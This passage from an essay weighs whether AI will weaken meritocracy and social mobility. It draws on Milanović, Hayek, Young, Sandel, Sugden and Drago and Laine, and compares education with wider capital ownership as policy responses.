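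In the United States, high wages and large capital incomes increasingly go to the same people. Berman and Milanović traced this overlap from 1950 to 2020 in *Homoploutia*, their word for being rich in both. According to Milanović and Gilman (2026), in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, about 3% of Americans are in the top tenth for both labour income and capital income. If the two were unrelated, the share would be 1%. In Mexico it is below 1%, because well-paid doctors and lawyers there rarely own enough to be in the top tenth for capital income.

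Milanović and Gilman connect this to a failed prediction by the political theorist James Burnham, who in 1941 expected managers to displace capitalists. Instead, managers used their high salaries to become capitalists themselves. The summary of the essay's Italian edition, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale*, predicts that the overlap will now end in one way or another. If AI ends it by cutting the salaries of people who already own shares, the correlation falls, but the table suggests that this would offset only a small part of the rise in inequality. The next generation of managers would also lack the salaries that earlier managers used to buy shares.

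### Ability, effort and contribution

Whether people owe their assets less to merit depends on what merit means. It can mean ability (what a person can do), effort (how hard she works to do it) or contribution (what other people get from it).

Suppose two translators each deliver ten pages for $300. One is gifted and needs five hours, while the other needs ten. They differ in ability and effort, but the client pays them the same because the pages are equally good. If AI then cuts the price to $30, both lose 90% of their pay, even though they are as able and hard-working as before and their pages are just as useful to readers.

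Markets have rewarded ability and effort only indirectly, through contribution, which they have measured only by what buyers will pay for a little more of it. In *Equality, Value, and Merit*, a chapter of his 1960 book *The Constitution of Liberty*, the economist Friedrich Hayek defended markets but denied that they reward merit. He used "merit" only for praiseworthy conduct, which is close to effort. He regarded a good mind or a fine voice as luck, for which its owner deserves no credit. Someone who tries hard may have great merit even if they fail, while success by accident involves none.

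Hayek thought it impossible to pay people by merit in this sense, because an employer would have to know how much skill, energy and confidence each person had and how well they had used them. He also thought it undesirable, because customers want the most useful result for the least sacrifice, and therefore the least merit. He mentions a pianist who said he would perform even if he had to pay.

In Hayek's view, markets never rewarded merit, so AI cannot end a system that does. He accepted market pay because people can use it to judge how much effort a task is worth. When electricians are paid well, more people train for the job, and when computers earn high returns, investors build more of them. When a site in San Francisco doubles in value, some owners may build higher, but nobody can make more land. Hayek's defence is therefore weaker for windfalls on land than for wages.

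Capital income seems least deserved when merit is defined as effort. Milanović (2025), in *New capitalism III*, points out that earning $100 in wages takes concentration or physical work, while earning $100 from capital takes only a decision about where to invest. He suggests that half or more of a very low wage just compensates the worker for the strain of earning it. This comparison leaves out how people got the money they invested. A nurse may have worked and saved for 20 years to buy the same shares that an heir inherited.

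Premise 5 is harder to defend when rewards are judged by contribution, because machines add to output and someone had to save to pay for them. A founder's shares may also reflect great ability. The premise is most convincing for inheritances and rising land values, and least convincing for savings and new companies.

### Whether losing a meritocracy would be bad

Michael Young, the British sociologist who made the word "meritocracy" famous, meant it as a warning. His satire *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958) describes a Britain that ranks people by IQ and effort until a revolt in 2033. In *Down with meritocracy*, Young (2001) complained that politicians had adopted the word as an ideal. He thought it sensible to appoint people to jobs on merit, but he worried that those selected would harden into a class with no room for others.

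In his account, ability used to be spread among the classes more or less at random. Schools and universities then picked out the able children and moved them into one class, which learned to pass its position on to its children. The working class lost natural leaders such as Ernest Bevin, who left school at 11 and became foreign secretary. People whom schools had judged to lack merit were left "morally naked", without an excuse for their position. The winners could be smugger than people who had got on through nepotism, who knew that they owed their positions to their parents.

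Hayek disagreed with Young about most of politics but reached a similar conclusion. He wrote that a society in which everyone took a high income as proof of merit would probably be harder on unsuccessful people than one that admitted the two had no necessary connection. If both are right, an economy in which fortunes plainly come from inheritance or lucky timing might humiliate people less than today's does, even if fewer could rise.

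The philosopher Michael Sandel, in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020), blames meritocracy for much of the anger in recent politics. He says in Harvard's *Michael Sandel saw it coming* (2026) that people at the top assume their success is their own doing, and that many working people feel that graduates look down on them. He would teach young people to work hard but acknowledge their luck. Sandel doesn't think Hayek's distinction between merit and market value solves the problem, because a rich person can be just as proud of contributing value as of having merit. He wants citizens to debate which work contributes most to the common good.

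Robert Sugden (2022), in *Markets, merit and the dignity of labour*, answers that this makes Sandel the real meritocrat, because Sandel wants rewards to follow a ranking of moral worth, whereas Hayek only described how markets set pay. Sugden imagines two equally good cleaners, Rosie in a hospital and Sally in a casino. If health care matters more than gambling, Rosie contributes more in Sandel's sense. But paying her more for the same work would be strange, and telling Sally that her work is less admirable would hardly add to her dignity. A taxi driver could not judge his own contribution in this sense, because he would not know why his passengers were travelling.

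Sugden also doubts that making a small contribution is humiliating in itself. Bill Gates may well contribute thousands of times more than his gardener, but they can deal with each other respectfully because Gates wants a tidy garden and the gardener wants the wage.

Sugden's criticism of the ranking is convincing, and it applies to any attempt to replace market pay with official judgements of merit once AI has reduced the pay of skilled people. He prefers three more modest principles: people should have fair chances regardless of sex, ethnicity or social class; everyone able to work should have some way to earn a decent living; and everyone should have a decent standard of living whatever happens. If the argument about AI is right, AI threatens the second principle most directly, because people can earn a living from work only if somebody will pay for it.

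Whether AI would change people's beliefs about merit is uncertain. Matt Bruenig (2026), in *Will AI Destroy the Meritocracy?*, notes that physical strength mattered more before industrialisation, and hopes that intelligence will lose its prestige in the same way. If being clever paid as little as being fast at mental arithmetic, few people would think it entitled them to 20 times someone else's income. But Bruenig admits that society might choose another indicator of merit and remain just as unequal. In Commonweal's *The Coming Hyper-Meritocracy* (2026), Tom De Luca forecasts the opposite, that AI will strengthen the belief that elites deserve their position and provoke a new populist revolt.

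### Why Laine expects fewer people to rise

Laine's main concern about individuals is that AI could leave ambitious people without money fewer ways to become powerful. *The Intelligence Curse*, which he wrote with Drago, discusses several of these ways. Investors share a start-up's profits with its founder because they need the founder. If AI could run companies, an investment fund could launch hundreds of them without founders. Scientists would lose their chance of fame first in fields where answers are easy to check. Political thinkers have been influential partly because genius is rare, and a new ideology would attract little attention among thousands written by AI. Drago and Laine expect politics to change least, since most voters will probably want a human to represent them.

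In each case, talent has been valuable to people with money who could not easily buy it. Once they can buy copies of it, talented people have much less bargaining power.

Suppose a programmer has $10,000 and an heir has $1 million, and both earn 10% a year. The heir starts out 100 times richer. If the programmer also saves $50,000 a year from her salary, after 20 years she has about $2.9 million and the heir has $6.7 million, so the heir is only 2.3 times richer. If AI takes away the salary, both still end up with nearly seven times what they started with, but the programmer has only $67,000 and the heir is still 100 times richer.

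Drago and Laine's best case is a richer and more unequal Norway, where everybody lives well but those with power owe it to a relative who worked at OpenAI before AI replaced human labour. Birthplace would also matter more, because rich countries would have less reason to admit immigrants whose work they no longer needed.

The argument depends on AI replacing nearly all valuable human work. Drago and Laine accept that AI has so far made it easier to start a company, since a small team can do more without hiring. People without money could therefore find it easier to rise for some years and then much harder, so a few years of more people starting companies would not refute the argument.

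### When the bottleneck moves

One reply to Laine is that future society would not be static, because value would keep moving to whatever was scarcest. If anyone could buy talent, the gains would go to those who control chip factories, electricity or rare minerals. The word "capital" would then be too broad to be useful, since an ice-cream van and a mineral refinery are both capital but would have very different futures. Retailers could lose heavily if ordinary customers had less to spend. Technology has also displaced earlier elites who thought their position was permanent.

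Chip factories and power stations are capital too, so this reply is mostly about which owners gain. Suppose the economy has ten industries of equal size, and AI makes one of them ten times as valuable and halves the value of the rest. A family with all its money in one of the losing industries loses half of it. A family with equal amounts in all ten gains 45%, while a family with no assets gains nothing.

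Even great upheaval among companies could leave the same families at the top, because rich families can protect themselves by diversifying. Upheaval is more likely to change who is rich if a new bottleneck belongs to people who were not rich before, as when a data-centre developer offered homeowners in Ashburn millions of dollars each. Those homeowners would rise through luck, and a talented person without property near a power line would have no similar opportunity. The prospect of upheaval is therefore a good reason to doubt that today's owners are safe, but a weak reason to doubt that people will find it harder to rise by working.

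### Inherited talent and inherited money

Some critics would deny that society becomes less fair when the rewards for owning land rise and the rewards for talent fall. Nobody earns the genes or upbringing that make them clever. Hayek wrote that being born to rich parents involves no more merit, and no more injustice, than being born to kind or intelligent ones.

This is a strong argument about what people deserve, and it rules out the simplest form of premise 5, in which pay for talent is deserved and rent is not. But inherited money and inherited talent differ in ways that affect mobility. Talent usually needs work before it earns anything. A person can work only so many hours, whereas a fortune can keep growing. And parents can leave their children all their shares but can't be sure of passing on their ability.

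The last difference compounds over generations. If children inherit 40% of their parents' advantage on average, about 6% of it remains after three generations, compared with about 51% if they inherit 80%. These percentages are illustrative, but an economy could become much less mobile in this way even if talent and money were equally undeserved.

Critics can also say that skill already depended on family wealth. Scambler's *Milanovic, Homoploutia and Credentialism* quotes a book by Milanović, which describes a cycle in which rich parents buy their children an expensive education and the children turn it back into money. The degree then hides the advantage of being born rich. Hart and Steinbaum, in *Liberate the Meritocrats*, go further and doubt that elite professionals are paid for skill at all. They attribute the high salaries to connections, marks of status and a willingness to work 14-hour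 days. They compare elite education to foot-binding in China, which showed that a family was rich without making anybody more productive.

In Spence's theory, a signal reveals ability if it is easier for able people to acquire, but wealth if it is mainly easier for rich people to acquire. Hart and Steinbaum offer no measurements, and they concede that many graduates of elite universities are exceptionally bright and hard-working, so a degree probably reveals some of both. To the extent that it reveals wealth, AI that made the degree worthless would do less harm to meritocracy than premise 5 implies.

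Rich parents would still have money to pass on, however. Suppose a $300,000 education raises a graduate's pay by $30,000 a year, while the same sum invested at 5% would earn $15,000. Rich parents buy the education, and a poor child who wins a full scholarship gains just as much from it. If AI then cuts the pay advantage to $10,000 and raises the return on investment to 7%, rich parents can give their child the $300,000 to invest instead, which earns $21,000 a year. The poor child can't take her scholarship as money to invest, so she gains only $10,000 a year.

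Hayek argued that if the law stopped parents from leaving fortunes to their children, parents would find them good positions instead, which would do society more harm. Conversely, if good positions lose their value, we should expect parents to rely more on leaving fortunes.

### Expert help for people without money or contacts

AI also gives people help that used to require money. A landlord who could pay for 50 hours of a lawyer's time had a large advantage over a tenant who could pay for none, and could often win by making the case long and expensive. With AI, the tenant might get the equivalent of 50 hours and the landlord 500. If the first few hours of expert work matter most, the two are now much more evenly matched.

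AI help reduces inequality more clearly when people aren't competing with each other. A correct explanation of a medical test is just as useful to a patient if a richer patient also has one. In Argentina, AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated adults on a business task, and some Danish workers used chatbots to move into better-paid occupations. These are real gains for people with little money, but Laine gives them little weight because the argument concerns a later stage.

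But AI supplies expertise more readily than contacts. It can explain how to apply for a job, but a useful recommendation has to come from someone the employer trusts. People also have to use AI to benefit from it. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an IMF working paper, estimates that AI currently saves time worth $2.7 trillion. In developing economies, however, it finds that AI use is largely confined to a small group of professionals, and that adoption is harder in countries where English is not an official language.

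Leigh adds that cheap expertise threatens countries such as India and the Philippines, which export services to richer ones. AI might give a student in Manila excellent free tutoring but also eliminate the office job she is studying for.

### What evidence on the next generation would show

Researchers could test these views by comparing people's incomes with their early ability and their parents' wealth. They would rank everyone from 1 to 100 on each and estimate

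income rank at 35 = constant + a × test-score rank at 15 + b × parents' wealth rank

Parents' wealth also affects test scores. If each extra place in the wealth ranking raises a child by 0.4 places in the test score ranking, the total effect of parents' wealth is b + 0.4a. The numbers below are invented to show what each view predicts.

| | a | b | Total effect of parents' wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
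| Before AI | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Laine is right | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Family wealth matters as before, but less through skill | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Cheap expert help matters most | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

The total effect of parents' wealth could distinguish between the three later cases. It rises only if Laine is right, stays the same if rich families merely replace tuition with gifts, and falls if AI makes up for what poor families lack. A fall in the reward for test scores could not distinguish between them, because ability loses most of its value in all three.

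The incomes would have to include returns on capital and gifts from parents, because wages alone would leave out the transfers Laine has in mind. Researchers would also need to compare places or occupations that AI affected at different times, since house prices and taxes can change mobility too.

The claim about bottlenecks would be better tested by measuring how many of the richest families in 2045 are new to that group. If present owners lose their position, many should be. Researchers could then check whether the newcomers started out poor, comfortable or already rich. Only newcomers from ordinary families would contradict Laine's prediction.

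AI's effect on mobility also depends on whether mobility means doing better than one's parents or changing position relative to other people. If AI doubled every family's income, all children would be richer than their parents had been, but none would have moved up the income ranking. Drago and Laine's version of Norway would have high mobility by the first measure and very little by the second.

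The decisive data don't exist yet, because someone who left university at 22 in 2023 won't turn 35 until 2036. Data on the parents of people in good first jobs, or of the founders of new companies, could provide earlier evidence, but many people from poor families catch up later, and a few years of data could mislead.

The only evidence so far comes from before AI. Milanović and Gilman write that the overlap between high earners and large owners in the United States has grown almost exactly in step with income inequality and the fall in mobility between generations. Many other things changed in the United States after 1980, so this doesn't show that the overlap reduced mobility. According to Oxford Political Review's *Rethinking Inequality* (2026), Milanović believes that unequal incomes turn almost directly into unequal opportunities for children. If so, the rise in inequality from 50 to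 69 in the first example would itself reduce mobility, even if employers hired every applicant fairly.

### More education or wider ownership

The usual response when technology changes the demand for skill is more education. The alternative is to give more people a share of the capital, such as through the universal basic capital described earlier. The formula for total income shows when each works better. The table compares the effect of halving the spread of wages with that of halving the spread of capital income.

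| | Before AI (wages 40, capital income 20) | After AI (wages 20, capital income 60) |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 50 | 69 |
| Education halves the spread of wages | 32 | 64 |
| Wider ownership halves the spread of capital income | 44 | 41 |

Education reduces inequality much less after AI than before it, while wider ownership reduces it much more. After AI, even perfectly equal wages would leave a spread of 60, wider than before AI. Paying out a third of all capital income equally would bring the spread back to 50.

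Pay in jobs exposed to AI has changed little so far, so the first column is probably still the better guide for someone choosing a course today. But education takes many years to affect the workforce, and a government that waits for the second column to come true will start late on broadening ownership. Small investment accounts would not be enough to replace lost pay. If every newborn received $1,000, invested at 7% a year, the account would hold about $3,400 at age 18. Replacing $20,000 a year in lost salary at the same return would take about $286,000.

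AI could also make education less equal. Bruenig expects that curious people will use AI as a patient tutor, while people who learn only under pressure will let it do their work. Schools could partly prevent this by having students work under supervision, but that would require teachers as well as software.

Wider ownership through a fund that makes equal payments narrows the gap between the top and the bottom, but it doesn't give anyone a way to move up. The payments also meet only one of Sugden's principles, the guarantee of a decent standard of living. Sugden argues that workers get self-respect from making something other people want and from buying things with money they have earned. In Center for Humane Technology's *Is AI Productivity Worth Our Humanity?* (2025), Sandel likewise worries about what happens to people when their role at work disappears, even in a rich society.

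A wage subsidy for low-paid workers would preserve some of that role. Sandel proposes one, and Sugden considers it an effective way to support these workers. The subsidy works as long as employers are willing to pay the worker something. If they would not employ her even for free, as with the human tutor in the earlier example, the state would have to pay for the whole job.

Drago and Laine doubt that governments will redistribute capital on a large scale. They rely on *The Great Leveler*, a history which concludes that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics, and hardly ever from deliberate policy. In the economies it covers, rulers and owners still needed most people's work, and workers could strike for a better share. If AI removes that bargaining power, citizens will find it easier to win a share of capital before their work loses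 its value than afterwards.
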